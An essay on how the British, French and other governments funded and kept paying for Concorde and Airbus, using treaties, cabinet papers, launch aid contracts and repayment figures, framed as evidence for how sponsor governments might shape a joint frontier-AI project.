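# Commercial expectations in Airbus and Concorde, and what they suggest about a joint AI project

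## How governments paid for Concorde and Airbus

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, and Airbus, the European planemaker that now delivers more jets than Boeing, are the two large cases of governments joining to pay for civil aircraft. They are relevant to a possible joint AI project, in which several governments would fund and oversee a developer of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. If governments were its only owners, the project would have no private shareholders pressing it for profit, but the governments might want their loans repaid, export sales, factories at home, or the credit for getting there first. Some of those demands could hurry the work as much as a stock market does.

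A sponsor government is one that pays for a joint project through grants, loans or share purchases. Airliner projects provide about sixty years of evidence on what sponsor governments ask for.

### The two programmes in outline

Julian Amery, Britain's Minister of Aviation, signed the Concorde treaty with the French ambassador in London on 29 November 1962. Its first article required the two countries to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally, "as strictly as possible" (UK Government, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). The two governments agreed to measure each country's work share, meaning its part of the design and production work, by the money spent on work there. A minister confirmed in Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (terms on which one party could leave) (Hansard, 1973).

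On the day of signing, Amery told the House of Commons to expect a first flight in 1966, airline service by 1970 and a British bill of £75 million to £85 million (Hansard, 1962). Concorde first flew in March 1969 and entered airline service in 1976. According to Avi-Go's *Concorde*, the manufacturers completed 20 aircraft, British Airways and Air France flew seven each, and the last flight was on 26 November 2003. The Works in Progress essay *How Airbus took off* (2025) estimates that Concorde cost £16 billion to develop in today's money, roughly ten times as much as the Boeing 727.

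Amery openly justified the spending on commercial grounds. In 1962 he told Parliament that the aircraft had "every chance, if we press on with it now", of winning a substantial part of the world market for supersonic airliners, and that the chance would not return. This hope is a commercial expectation, meaning a sponsor's demand that a project sell, repay, profit or win market share. His urgency resembles what people in AI call race pressure, an incentive to develop or release AI faster than safety work allows because a rival may get there first. The two were linked because the expected revenue depended on being first. When an opposition MP asked how many sales would cover the cost, Amery gave no figure, but answered that the market would be fairly large and the price fairly high if Concorde had no competitor. However, a minister presenting a treaty to Parliament has reason to sound urgent.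 Nothing in Amery's answers suggests skimping on tests, and the aircraft entered service six years late.

Airbus started from a plainer idea, a short-haul jet for the growing number of people who wanted to fly cheaply. Airbus' *Our History* traces the project to July 1967, when French, German and British ministers agreed to develop an "airbus" together. That September they divided the work, with 37.5% each for France and Britain and 25% for Germany. Britain withdrew in 1969, but France and West Germany went ahead. On 18 December 1970 the French firm Aérospatiale and the German group Deutsche Airbus set up a consortium, Airbus Industrie, and each took a half share. A Spanish firm joined in 1971, and British Aerospace took a 20% share in 1979. The first model, the A300, entered service in May 1974 and sold slowly. The economists Baldwin and Krugman date Airbus' first significant market share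 to the late 1970s. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into EADS, and in 2001 EADS and the British partner turned the consortium into a single company.

The market had looked closed to new manufacturers. In 1970 Boeing held 60% of it and Douglas 26%, according to *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*, a case study by the advocacy group American Compass. Airbus' *Our key figures* (2026) puts the company's total deliveries at 16,811 aircraft by the end of February 2026. *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (Catchpole, 2026) reports 621 Airbus deliveries in the first ten months of 2026 and 524 from Boeing, which gives Airbus 54% of the pair's total. Airbus took 1,376 orders over the same months, or 1,305 after cancellations, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). In October alone, Airbus took 202 orders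 and Boeing took 165.

Airbus will probably miss its target of 870 jet deliveries in 2026. Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reports that it would have to deliver 160 in December to reach that total. Its monthly record is 138, set in December 2019, according to the German trade report *Airbus wird sein Auslieferungsziel wohl verfehlen, Boeing schafft die 737-Vorgabe nicht*.

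### Why an airliner is hard to finance

A manufacturer spends years on design, tooling and tests before it earns anything, then recovers the money gradually through sales, if at all. Ignoring interest, the number of aircraft it must sell to break even is the development cost divided by the margin on each one, which is the price minus the cost of building it. The Airbus A380, a double-decker that entered service in 2007, shows how far sales can fall short. Works in Progress puts its development cost at $25 billion, and Airbus delivered 251 of them. To recover that cost, Airbus would have needed a margin of about $100 million on each aircraft, when a large jet sells for somewhat over $200 million.

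Interest makes the financial result worse. At 8.7% a year, a dollar that arrives fifteen years after the spending was worth only 29 cents when the spending took place. Gellman Research Associates' *An Economic and Financial Review of Airbus Industrie* (1990), a consultancy's study for the US Commerce Department, used that rate as the average cost of commercial borrowing in Europe. It forecast that the A330 and A340, launched together in 1987, would produce a surplus of $3.2 billion by 2008 before interest, but no profit once interest was included.

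None of the Airbus programmes passed this test, and the consultants concluded that a privately financed firm would not have invested in any of them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the US government was in a trade dispute with Europe over Airbus, the consultants' informants were anonymous, and the forecasts relied on guesses about prices and sales up to eighteen years ahead. These doubts don't change the fact that returns are worth less the longer an investor has to wait for them.

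The cost of building each aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them, because workers get quicker and managers improve the process. A common rule of thumb for airframes is that each doubling of total output cuts the labour in the next aircraft by about a fifth. By that rule, the 20th aircraft, where Concorde production stopped, takes about 38% of the labour of the first, and the 500th takes about 14%.

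The world buys few airliners. When Gellman Research Associates did their work, it bought several hundred a year. Because costs fall with volume, only a few manufacturers can build enough of any one type to get their costs down, and a latecomer may find that rivals already have the orders it needed. The consultants thought the market for a new supersonic airliner would probably sustain only one manufacturer. These economists were reasoning as Amery had in 1962, and their argument explains why a sponsor who wants sales may also want to move quickly. Airbus is an exception, since it came late and still succeeded, but its sponsors kept paying while it caught up.

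Works in Progress argues that it may be nearly impossible to develop airliners without a government backstop, either subsidies, as at Airbus, or reliable military orders, as at Boeing. Boeing based the fuselage of its first jet airliner, the 707, on the same prototype as an American military tanker. The argument is plausible, but a backstop doesn't guarantee success. Lockheed had plenty of military work, yet it lost billions on its L-1011 airliner and stopped making airliners.

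### Paymaster, lender, shareholder

A government can sponsor a project in three different roles. As a paymaster, it covers the costs and gets back whatever the sales bring in. The British and French governments were mainly paymasters for Concorde from 1962 on. Amery said that the British government would pay most of Britain's share of the cost, with an "appropriate contribution" from the firms. The treaty entitled the two countries to equal shares of the proceeds and set no date for repayment.

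From the A300 onwards, Airbus's sponsor governments lent it money through launch aid. *Time for Europe to scrap launch aid?* (European Sources Online, 2005) explains that launch aid is a government loan for developing an aircraft, which the manufacturer repays through a royalty on sales. If few aircraft sell, the government recovers little of its money. Gellman Research Associates estimated that France, West Germany and Britain had paid out $8.2 billion in support of all kinds by 1990, and that governments had provided almost three quarters of the development funds for Airbus aircraft.

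When Airbus ran short of money, governments went back to funding it outright instead of lending. The original A300 lost a great deal of cash even with launch aid, and according to the consultants, governments covered part of the loss with production subsidies and new share capital for the partner firms. West Germany also committed almost $3 billion towards Deutsche Airbus's production costs, with no requirement to repay.

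A shareholder state is a government that owns part of a company, and so has votes, dividends or a veto. France was one from the start of both programmes, because it owned Sud Aviation, the French airframe builder for Concorde, and then Aérospatiale, which absorbed it. An opposition MP said in the 1962 debate that state ownership would make the project far easier for the French. Britain's manufacturers were private at the time. The British state took ownership of Rolls-Royce, which by then made Concorde's engine, in 1971, and created British Aerospace from the main airframe companies in 1977. It owned British Aerospace when the company joined Airbus in 1979, and sold its shares in 1981 and 1985. The Spanish partner was also a state firm, but Deutsche Airbus belonged to the carmaker Daimler-Benz by 1990.

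All of these were shares in the partner firms. Governments could hold shares in a company that directly controlled Airbus only after the mergers of 2000 and 2001, and France, Germany and Spain are minority shareholders today. American Compass (2023) cites a 2010 World Trade Organization finding that Airbus had already received billions of dollars in share transfers and equity infusions between 1987 and 1998.

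A government's role in a project affects what it wants from it. A lender that collects a levy, a fixed sum for each aircraft delivered, gains from every delivery, even one on which the manufacturer loses money. A shareholder that wants dividends would rather the manufacturer didn't make that sale. A government that funds the work to support a factory town may not care much either way, as long as the work continues. The same government often held two or three of these roles at once, so its aims could easily conflict. Some of those aims were not commercial. Gellman Research Associates thought that the Airbus governments expected high-technology jobs and a stimulus to other advanced industries, and that they valued the consortium as an example of European cooperation they would be reluctant to break up.

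### A partnership without accounts of its own

Until 2001, Airbus Industrie was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French form of joint venture in which member firms pool some of their activities and otherwise stay separate. The consortium ran flight testing, sales, marketing and customer support, and gave airlines one organisation to deal with. The partners built the aircraft. The French made the cockpit, the British the wings, the Germans most of the fuselage and the Spanish the horizontal tailplane. A supervisory board, whose first chairman was the West German politician Franz-Josef Strauss, decided how to divide the work on new models.

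Such a body need not publish its financial results and pays no tax on its profits unless it chooses to, according to *Long-Term Viability of U.S.-European Union Aircraft Agreement Uncertain* (1994), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Each partner recorded its Airbus costs and earnings in its own books, alongside its other aerospace business. Nobody published consolidated accounts, which add up all the members' figures and cancel out what they charge one another. Gellman Research Associates found no separate results for Airbus and no data on what the members had invested in it. This lack of information was partly why the Commerce Department wanted a study.

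An outsider in 1990 could therefore count the aircraft but could not tell whether they made money. Sponsor governments knew more, though perhaps not much more. A government could look into its own national firm, but that firm did only part of the work, and if it got a good price for its wings, it would look profitable whether or not the finished aircraft was.

There is no single set of accounts, so the evidence comes from several kinds of source. Treaty and cabinet papers can show what ministers knew about Concorde's prospects and what reasons they gave one another for continuing. Loan contracts, repayment figures and trade rulings are the closest thing to a record of what the lenders asked for and got back. Archives can't show how the market would have looked without Airbus, so economists have estimated this with models, and their results vary with their assumptions. Company histories cover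 customers and the division of work well, but failures less well. Accident inquiries provide evidence about whether projects were rushed, because investigators had to ask whether competition between manufacturers had affected safety. AI has no such history yet, but proposals for a joint project can at least show the votes, payments and vetoes proposed for governments.

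## Treaty and cabinet records on why Concorde continued

By the mid-1960s, British ministers knew that Concorde would not recover its development cost, but they kept paying for it for almost twenty years. Their cabinet papers are now open, and in 1998 some of the ministers, officials and engineers involved met at the Science Museum in London to argue about the project. Kenneth Owen's *Concorde* (2002) contains the transcript of that seminar, the treaty and the main British documents.

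### A treaty without an exit

The 1962 treaty has seven short articles. The equal sharing in Article 1 applied to the airframe, engines, equipment and spares taken together, so the partners could split any one of these unevenly as long as the total balanced. Britain expected to do about 70% of the engine development and 40% of the airframe. Article 5 set up a committee of officials to supervise the work. The treaty had no cost ceiling, deadline, sales target or break clause. A minister confirmed in Hansard in 1973 that it also did not define how far the aircraft could change before it counted as a redesign.

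Splitting costs equally works badly when they rise. Each government owed half of every overrun, including those caused by the other country's firms, and neither could refuse to pay without breaking the treaty. This arrangement was an extreme case of a soft budget constraint, the expectation that a sponsor will pay more if the project overspends.

British ministers apparently left out the break clause on purpose. Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, asked about it. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, replied that nobody could begin so large a joint project by planning to abandon it. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that they had objected to the omission and been told that the French usually backed out. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first suggested a joint aircraft to the French in 1959, was more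 worried about his own government. He was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a joint one harder to cancel.

All of this comes from memory, decades later. Benjamin searched the files and found no record of why the clause was missing.

The commitment also grew quickly. In July 1962 officials were drafting an agreement for feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November the agreement covered designing an aircraft, and by 29 November it covered producing one as well.

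### What the Cabinet knew in 1962

R. A. Butler, the Deputy Prime Minister, chaired the committee that examined the proposal. In a memorandum to the Cabinet that November, he put the cost of development at £150 million, give or take at least £20 million, and warned that it was more likely to rise than fall. He put the likely market at "substantially less than 170" aircraft. Most of the committee thought that the case could not rest on normal expectations of an economic return. The manufacturers were keen but wanted public money for all the work before production. BOAC, the state airline that would have to fly the aircraft, said that it cared about having the best plane, not the first. Henry Brooke, who spoke for the Treasury, did not think the aircraft was commercially viable.

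A few weeks later, Amery told Parliament that Concorde had every chance of winning a substantial share of the market. He may well have believed this, but most of Butler's committee did not. According to Sir Peter Baldwin, who served in the Cabinet Secretariat, a different argument decided the matter. He remembered a listless discussion that ended when Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister, said "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". Macmillan's government was also trying to join the European Economic Community (EEC), where France had a veto.

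There was also pressure to move quickly. A committee of engineers and airline representatives had warned in 1959 that Britain would "never regain a competitive position" if it did not start soon. Some participants later told Owen that the need to stay ahead of a planned American supersonic airliner had led to hasty decisions based on simplistic estimates. The testing shows fewer signs of haste. Concorde flew about 5,500 hours of test and route-proving flights, against fewer than 1,500 for the Boeing 747. The gap is partly due to the difficulty of the aircraft, as the control system for the engine air intakes alone took more than 400 hours. Still, as far as these records show, the rush affected the decision to commit far more than it affected the testing.

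### The attempt to leave

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964 during an economic crisis. Within ten days it had published a plan to cut "prestige projects" and told the French that it wanted to re-examine Concorde. Nobody had consulted Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, who then had to fly to Paris to explain.

Jenkins thought the French handled the dispute brilliantly. They stayed calm, implied that Britain could not cancel without their agreement, and kept in reserve the threat of suing in the international court at The Hague. The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose and might owe about £200 million, more than double its share of the 1962 estimate. Denza, who had researched the question, explained that the court would make Britain compensate France for the losses caused by its withdrawal. France could then finish the aircraft and take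 the credit while Britain still paid half the bill. Jenkins also worried that opponents would bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending. In January 1965 he told the Commons that Britain would stand by the treaty.

Whether France would have sued is still unclear. Jenkins later received strong hints, which he could not verify, that the French were about to give up. Handel Davies, a government engineer who spoke to his French counterpart at the time, had no doubt that French officials were serious about suing. M. J. Michell, who later worked on Concorde at the Department of Trade and Industry, gathered from conversations many years afterwards that the French ministry's lawyers had expected to lose. If so, the threat worked because British ministers could not see the French legal advice. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on*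 (2019) gives an account in which France cut off all diplomatic communication, but that is hard to reconcile with Jenkins's two meetings with his French counterpart and the three formal French notes.

### Looking for a way out, 1966 to 1971

Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, reviewed the finances for Wilson in June 1966. If the manufacturers sold 150 Concordes at £6.5 million each, a levy averaging 7% would bring in about £65 million. Half would go to France, so Britain could hope to recover £30 million to £35 million of the £250 million it expected to spend. Trend thought the economic case for leaving the project was stronger than ever, but that leaving could cost nearly as much as staying. He advised that future agreements of this kind should include a cost ceiling.

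In January 1968 the Cabinet again compared the savings from cancelling Concorde with the costs. Cancelling might save £200 million, but it might also cost up to £200 million in damages and another £50 million in charges owed to British firms. Some ministers still wanted to cancel, because the savings would come at once and the damages perhaps three years later. Others objected that this amounted to a forced loan from the French.

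Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology and a Bristol MP, proposed a sales test instead. The two governments would agree on a minimum number of firm orders, and if the airlines had not placed them by the summer of 1969, Britain could withdraw with much less legal risk. Several of the ministers who demanded sales hoped Concorde would miss the target, because that would give them the exit that the treaty lacked. Benn and his French counterpart, Jean Chamant, exchanged letters in 1968 agreeing to judge the project by its commercial prospects. But Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* recounts that Britain took the letters to mean that an uneconomic Concorde should be cancelled, while France wanted to proceed regardless of the projections.

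The available sales figures were not much help either. By 1967, sixteen airlines held 74 "options" on Concorde, which were places in the delivery queue, held as a cheap hedge in case a rival airline bought one. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British airframe firm, called them "phoney orders".

Edward Heath's Conservatives had another chance to cancel Concorde when they won the election of June 1970. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) uses ministry files to trace how ministers handled their officials' advice. Officials told Geoffrey Rippon, the new Minister of Technology, that Concorde was "not an economic project" and that scrapping it would save about £150 million. Rippon told the Cabinet it was too early to judge. Officials at the Board of Trade, which was responsible for the state airlines, asked their minister to argue for cancellation, but he sent the Cabinet a paper that avoided the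 question.

The Attorney General now estimated possible damages at between £40 million and £230 million. That September, Trend advised that even if ministers wrote off everything already spent, they would lose all future spending as well. Heath decided to wait for flight tests. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, who headed a new policy staff serving the whole Cabinet, wrote: "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." He still advised continuing for political reasons, and the Cabinet agreed in December, when Britain was close to joining the EEC.

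Meanwhile, spending on Concorde was displacing aircraft that airlines were more likely to buy. Britain left the Airbus programme in 1969, partly to support a British wide-body design, the BAC 3-11. It cancelled that design in 1970, partly because it could not afford both the BAC 3-11 and Concorde. Michell blamed Concorde for Britain's departure from Airbus. John McEnery, who had handled aircraft projects at the embassy in Bonn, blamed a choice to spend the money on a new Rolls-Royce engine, though both explanations could be right.

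### How £150 million became £1,070 million

Owen attributes much of the rise in cost to design changes, devaluation and inflation, but does not give an amount for each. Converting each estimate to January 1974 prices with the retail price index would give a rough split.

| Date of estimate | Joint development cost | At January 1974 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £280–320 million |
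| June 1966, up to certification | £370 million | £610 million |
| June 1966, with later work and contingencies | £500 million | £820 million |
| July 1967 | £550–600 million | £880–960 million |
| March 1974 | £1,070 million | £1,070 million |

Inflation would have raised the 1962 figure to about £300 million, so it accounts for roughly £140 million of the increase. The other £770 million or so was real growth. Inflation's true share was probably somewhat larger, because wages rose faster than shop prices in these years. Much of the real growth came early. Even on the narrower of the two 1966 figures, the cost had doubled in real terms almost three years before the first flight.

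Weight caused much of it. Nick Gardner, who produced the government's cost estimates, described how each increase in weight led to another. A heavier aircraft needed a bigger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing. Engineers added a bulge to the wing to make room, but the bulge increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel. The extra fuel required a heavier structure, which needed a bigger wheel again. By Gardner's count, the engineers redesigned the whole aircraft at least twice.

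Political decisions made Concorde more expensive. Britain wanted an aircraft that could cross the Atlantic and France wanted one with a medium range, so the treaty required "equal attention" to both versions. The partners dropped the medium-range version in the mid-1960s, after it had delayed them by years. In 1965 Britain cancelled the TSR-2, a bomber that was to share Concorde's engine, so the Concorde budget had to cover the whole cost of developing that engine.

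The overruns were at least partly foreseeable. In 1967 Peter Champion, an analyst at the British Aircraft Corporation, forecast Concorde's weight, cost and schedule by comparing it with earlier projects. He predicted a weight of 400,000 lb, and the actual figure was 405,000 lb. The firm's managing director told him to tear up the paper containing the forecast, but later accepted it.

### Why France stayed

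According to Foreign Office papers cited by Sakade, the French government had several reasons to continue Concorde. President Pompidou thought that cancellation would damage France's prestige and his own. Ministers wanted to protect jobs around Toulouse and show that France could lead in advanced technology without the United States. After Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, cancelling Concorde would have looked like yielding to American pressure.

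France also wanted to acquire know-how. Benjamin recalled long disputes over who would make the brakes and the titanium honeycomb, which he attributed to French firms trying to obtain the technology. Public opinion was another reason to continue. Henri Perrier, a French flight-test engineer, thought that more than 90% of French opinion opposed cancellation in 1974, including the Communist Party, which found it hard to object to an aircraft for the rich because the Soviet Union was building one too.

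Jenkins had the impression that the French finance minister had doubts about Concorde, and in 1966 Trend wondered whether the French would be glad to stop if they could blame London. Each government may have spent part of the 1960s waiting for the other to take the blame for stopping. Most of this evidence comes from British observers, however, and French state papers could well change this account.

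### Benn's table of March 1974

Pan American dropped its options in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. When Labour returned to office in March 1974, Benn was again responsible for Concorde. On 18 March he published figures that earlier governments had kept secret (Hansard, 1974). They showed that none of the £1,070 million spent on development would be recovered, and that at any plausible price each aircraft would sell for less than it cost to build and support.

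His table gave Britain's share of the cost to public funds from April 1974 to April 1978. The lower figure in each range applies if all but two of the aircraft were sold, and the higher figure applies if only the nine already on order were sold.

| Option | Programme cost, £ million | With British Airways' investment, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 80 | 80 |
| Finish 16 aircraft | 115–155 | 205–245 |
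| Build 19, with minor improvements | 130–200 | 220–290 |
| Build four a year, with full further development | 300–400 | 390–490 |
| Manufacturers' full programme | 295–425 | 385–515 |

Stopping would still cost £80 million because the government would owe money to contractors and to workers who lost their jobs. Finishing the 16 aircraft would cost £35 million to £75 million more than stopping, or £125 million to £165 million more if the £90 million from British Airways for its Concordes is included. The second range is the better guide because the state owned British Airways, so the airline's payment only moved money from one public account to another.

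Concorde supported up to 21,000 British jobs. At 21,000 jobs, the extra cost was about £1,700 to £3,600 per job without the airline's investment, and £6,000 to £7,900 with it. Spread over the table's four years, the higher range is £1,500 to £2,000 per job per year, somewhat less than a male manual worker earned.

That seemingly fair price per job assumes that finishing 16 aircraft would preserve all 21,000 jobs for four years and that everyone laid off after a cancellation would have stayed unemployed. If it preserved only half of the jobs, the cost per job would double. Denis Healey, the Chancellor, told the Cabinet that cancellation would have only a modest effect on employment in the industry. A group of officials reported in April that the rest of the industry had plenty of work.

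The table also excluded interest and any losses British Airways might make flying the aircraft, which the airline put at £110 million over ten years. Including them would make finishing look worse. But the £80 million for stopping included no damages to France. An MP asked Benn about the legal position that afternoon, and he answered, "I have said nothing about that aspect."

Whether stopping in 1974 would have saved money depended on a legal risk that nobody could estimate reliably. The highest damages estimate from 1970, £230 million, comes to about £315 million at January 1974 prices. According to History of Government, the Attorney General in 1969 put the chance of "unacceptable costs" at fifty-fifty. At those odds the expected bill is roughly £157 million, which would cancel out most or all of the saving from stopping. With the lowest estimate, £40 million, the expected bill is under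 £30 million, and stopping is clearly cheaper. Sakade concludes that continuing cost Britain more than the penalty would have. That may be true of the decade as a whole, but it looks much less certain for the 1974 decision alone, and his evidence is the record of negotiations rather than a costed comparison.

In June, Wilson asked Jacques Chirac, the French Prime Minister, whether France would agree to abandon the project. Chirac refused and asked for three more aircraft. On 19 July, Wilson and the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to limit production to 16 aircraft. The British official in charge of Concorde recalled that this took them fifteen minutes. A further agreement that year made explicit that either side could refuse to authorise more production, which gave the treaty something like a break clause twelve years after it was signed.

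### Was it the Concorde fallacy?

A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Continuing to pay for a project because of its sunk costs is known as the "Concorde fallacy".

The sunk cost effect does appear in experiments. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent 90% of a $10 million budget when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Asked whether to spend the last 10%, 41 of 48 people said yes. In another version, the company had not started the project, and 10 of 60 people said they would put $1 million into it despite the same rival. Richard Klein and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), used a milder scenario. They asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football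 match in freezing weather with a ticket they had either paid for or been given, and found a small effect in the same direction.

Some of Concorde's sponsors showed traces of this kind of thinking. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if the project could only get over the next hump. Benn told Parliament that work which had taken "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" deserved respect.

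But the sunk-cost fallacy is a poor explanation of the main decisions. In June 1966 Britain had spent about £40 million and expected to spend another £210 million. Most of the spending was still to come, yet the Cabinet continued. Trend explicitly set past spending aside in 1970, and Benn's table counted only future costs. The sponsors also rejected the manufacturers' proposals for a quieter, longer-range Concorde, which would have most tempted someone desperate to rescue the original investment.

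The treaty explains more, because it meant that Britain could not count on saving money by leaving. The imaginary executives in the experiment faced no such constraint. Diplomacy also mattered, especially while Britain was trying to join the EEC, although by 1970 Foreign Office officials thought that withdrawal would have little effect on the negotiations. The importance of jobs is harder to judge. Michell did not remember them being as important as Europe or technological leadership, but Brian Trubshaw, Concorde's British test pilot, described a mass meeting at the Bristol factory where someone passed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on the workers. That may help explain why Benn fought for the aircraft in 1974.

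Ministers in 1966 or 1974 may have chosen sensibly among bad options, but the options were bad because ministers in 1962 had signed a treaty with no limits.

### Henderson's loss and Kelsey's files

In 1977 the economist David Henderson called Concorde and Britain's Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor two of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. He estimated their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, which Kelsey converts to about £33 billion in 2023 money. Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, thought government engineers had monopolised the advice ministers received. He also blamed a culture of official good manners, in which departments kept their doubts to themselves and nobody was personally responsible for being wrong.

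Kelsey, who had access to files that were still closed in 1977, agrees with part of this. Engineers who had spent their careers on high-speed flight ran the Concorde division, and they defended the aircraft after other senior officials in the same ministry wanted to cancel it. But they had no monopoly on advice, since the Treasury objected from the start. By 1970 the problem was that ministers were keeping officials' frank advice from the Cabinet.

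Kelsey also rejects Henderson's view that the government learned nothing. Planners in the mid-1960s expected to build 150 aircraft and equipped the factories to make three a month, so he considers stopping at 16 effectively a cancellation. This seems right about production but less persuasive about development, because the two governments had already spent most of the development money by 1974.

His findings also show the limits of cabinet papers. These are better evidence of what ministers told one another and which figures they had than of what they believed, and the 1970 papers left out much of what the ministers' own departments knew. The seminar fills some gaps, but its speakers had reputations to protect and were often fond of the aircraft. Neither source can establish what would have happened otherwise, so Kelsey's suggestion that Heath might have cancelled Concorde if he had seen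 the full advice in 1970 is plausible but impossible to check.

### The claim on British Airways' surpluses

The British government made one last attempt to get some money back in 1979, when it let British Airways write off the purchase price of its Concordes in return for 80% of any future operating surplus. The airline would keep only 20p of each extra pound it earned, so it had little incentive to earn more, and no surplus appeared. The government also went on paying to support the aircraft in service. In 1981 a parliamentary committee complained that the project "had acquired a life of its own and was out of control".

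The next year Leon Brittan, Chief Secretary to the Treasury, wrote that if British Airways would not take over the support costs, the government should arrange to end Concorde flights. Margaret Thatcher was known for her dislike of subsidies, and she would later worry that the Airbus A320 might become another Concorde. But she wrote on the letter that ending the flights would be bad for morale in Britain and that "Concorde must continue". Her comments appear in the file list of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Parliament (Select Committee report on future of Concorde aircraft)* (2013). In May she had noted that if the French kept up their support, Britain would have to do the same. In December she wrote that if British Airways made profits from Concorde, it should keep them, so she was willing to give up the government's share.

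British Airways and the government settled in March 1984. The airline paid £16.5 million, as Hansard (1984) records, and took over the support costs from 1 April. In return, the government dropped its 80% claim and handed over its stock of spare parts. Brian Walpole, who negotiated for the airline, thought it had come within about a month of refusing, and a government source told him that ministers had expected it to refuse. British Airways had no capital to repay and charged premium fares, and it went on to make an operating profit from Concorde. The £16.5 million was less than 2% of the roughly £880 million that the programme had cost British taxpayers.

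## Launch aid contracts, repayments and trade rulings

The Concorde treaty set no terms for repayment, and Britain was still negotiating over the project's small revenue more than twenty years later. Airbus's sponsors lent much of their money through launch aid, under contracts that set the repayment terms in advance. These contracts are fairly direct evidence of what the lenders asked for, and repayment figures sometimes show how much they received.

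### How a launch aid loan works

A manufacturer applies for launch aid when it is deciding whether to develop a new aircraft. Keith Hayward explains in *The Aviation Historian* that the British government could lend up to half of the development costs. Officials appraise the project and then negotiate a contract for that aircraft alone. UK Government Investments (UKGI), the state body that leads the talks, describes them in *Repayable Launch Investment*, whose title is the official British name for launch aid. UKGI works with the business department, the Treasury and outside financial, technical and legal advisers. They settle the government's target return, the levy on each aircraft, the security for the loan, the length of the contract and the definition of the product. That definition may decide whether the manufacturer still owes the levy on a longer or re-engined version twenty years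 later.

The government pays out the loan in stages during development and collects the levy once airlines start taking deliveries. A British minister called this a "risk and revenue sharing" investment in Hansard (2000) and said it was not a grant, because the firm had to repay it at a real rate of return, which is the yearly return after inflation.

Suppose a government lends 100 at the start of a project and wants a real return of 5%. All amounts are in the prices of that first year. The manufacturer expects to deliver 20 aircraft a year from year 5 to year 14. At 5%, a pound repaid in year 5 is worth 78p at the start, and one repaid in year 14 is worth 51p. A pound repaid in each of the ten years is worth £6.35 in total, so the manufacturer has to pay 100 ÷ 6.35, or about 15.7 a year. That is a levy of about 0.79 per aircraft, or 157 over all 200 aircraft.

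Sales forecasts are often wrong, however. With the levy fixed at 0.79, the government's return depends on what happens to deliveries.

| Deliveries | Total levy | Real return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year in years 5–14, as planned | 157 | 5.0% |
| 10 a year in years 5–14 | 79 | −2.5% |
| 40 a year in years 5–14 | 315 | 13.6% |
| 20 a year, three years late | 157 | 3.7% |

An ordinary loan on the same timetable would cost the manufacturer 15.7 a year whether or not anyone bought the aircraft. With launch aid, repayments halve when sales halve, and the government bears the loss. The government also gains when the aircraft sells better than expected, if the contract lets the levy continue. It therefore has a stake in sales much like a shareholder's, while the manufacturer avoids a fixed debt that could bankrupt it in a bad year.

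The levy has a mixed effect on the pressure to finish quickly. A three-year delay costs the lender about a quarter of its return, so the lender wants the aircraft on time. But the manufacturer owes nothing until it delivers, so it is under less pressure than it would be with a bank loan. The levy does little to punish lateness, so a government that wanted to hurry the work would have to use its other powers.

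### The British loan for the A320

Britain's Treasury and Department of Trade and Industry disagreed over launch aid for British Aerospace's part in the A320, a single-aisle jet that Airbus revealed in 1981. France had quickly promised its support. By 1982, Treasury officials thought the A320 would probably join a long list of state-backed "total disasters". They also objected on principle, because the government was privatising British Aerospace and ministers argued that the company should now raise its own money. The company was financially healthy, so the Treasury did not think it had "a very strong claim". The Department of Trade and Industry replied that it was "a cast-iron certainty" that British Aerospace would not take part without launch aid.

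The department may have been right about what British Aerospace would do, but that is weak evidence that the company needed the money. A firm that expects a government loan on good terms has no reason to offer to go ahead without one. British Aerospace had also paid for its share of earlier Airbus models itself, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1987), although the state had owned the company for part of that time.

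The government eventually lent the money, on terms that look like a compromise. Hansard (1986) records that British Aerospace had to repay £50 million of the £250 million on a fixed schedule between 1990 and 1992, regardless of how the aircraft sold. This protected the Treasury against a complete failure, but only for a fifth of the loan. The company would repay the other £200 million through a levy on sales, which officials had designed to give the government a positive real return. The government would pay nothing towards production.

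British Aerospace had received £105.1 million by January 1986 and £192.3 million by February 1987, when the prototype first flew. The aircraft entered service in 1988 and sold very well. According to Hansard (1997), the government lent a total of £249.3 million and had received £250.2 million by February 1997.

The government roughly broke even in cash terms, but lost money after inflation. If it lent the typical pound in 1986 and got it back in about 1992, when retail prices were roughly 40% higher, the £250.2 million it received was worth only about £180 million in 1986 money. Aviation Strategy's *What is launch aid?* (1999) puts the government's receipts at £334.6 million by 1998/99. With the same adjustment for inflation, that was worth about £240 million, so the government had still not quite recovered its loan in real terms.

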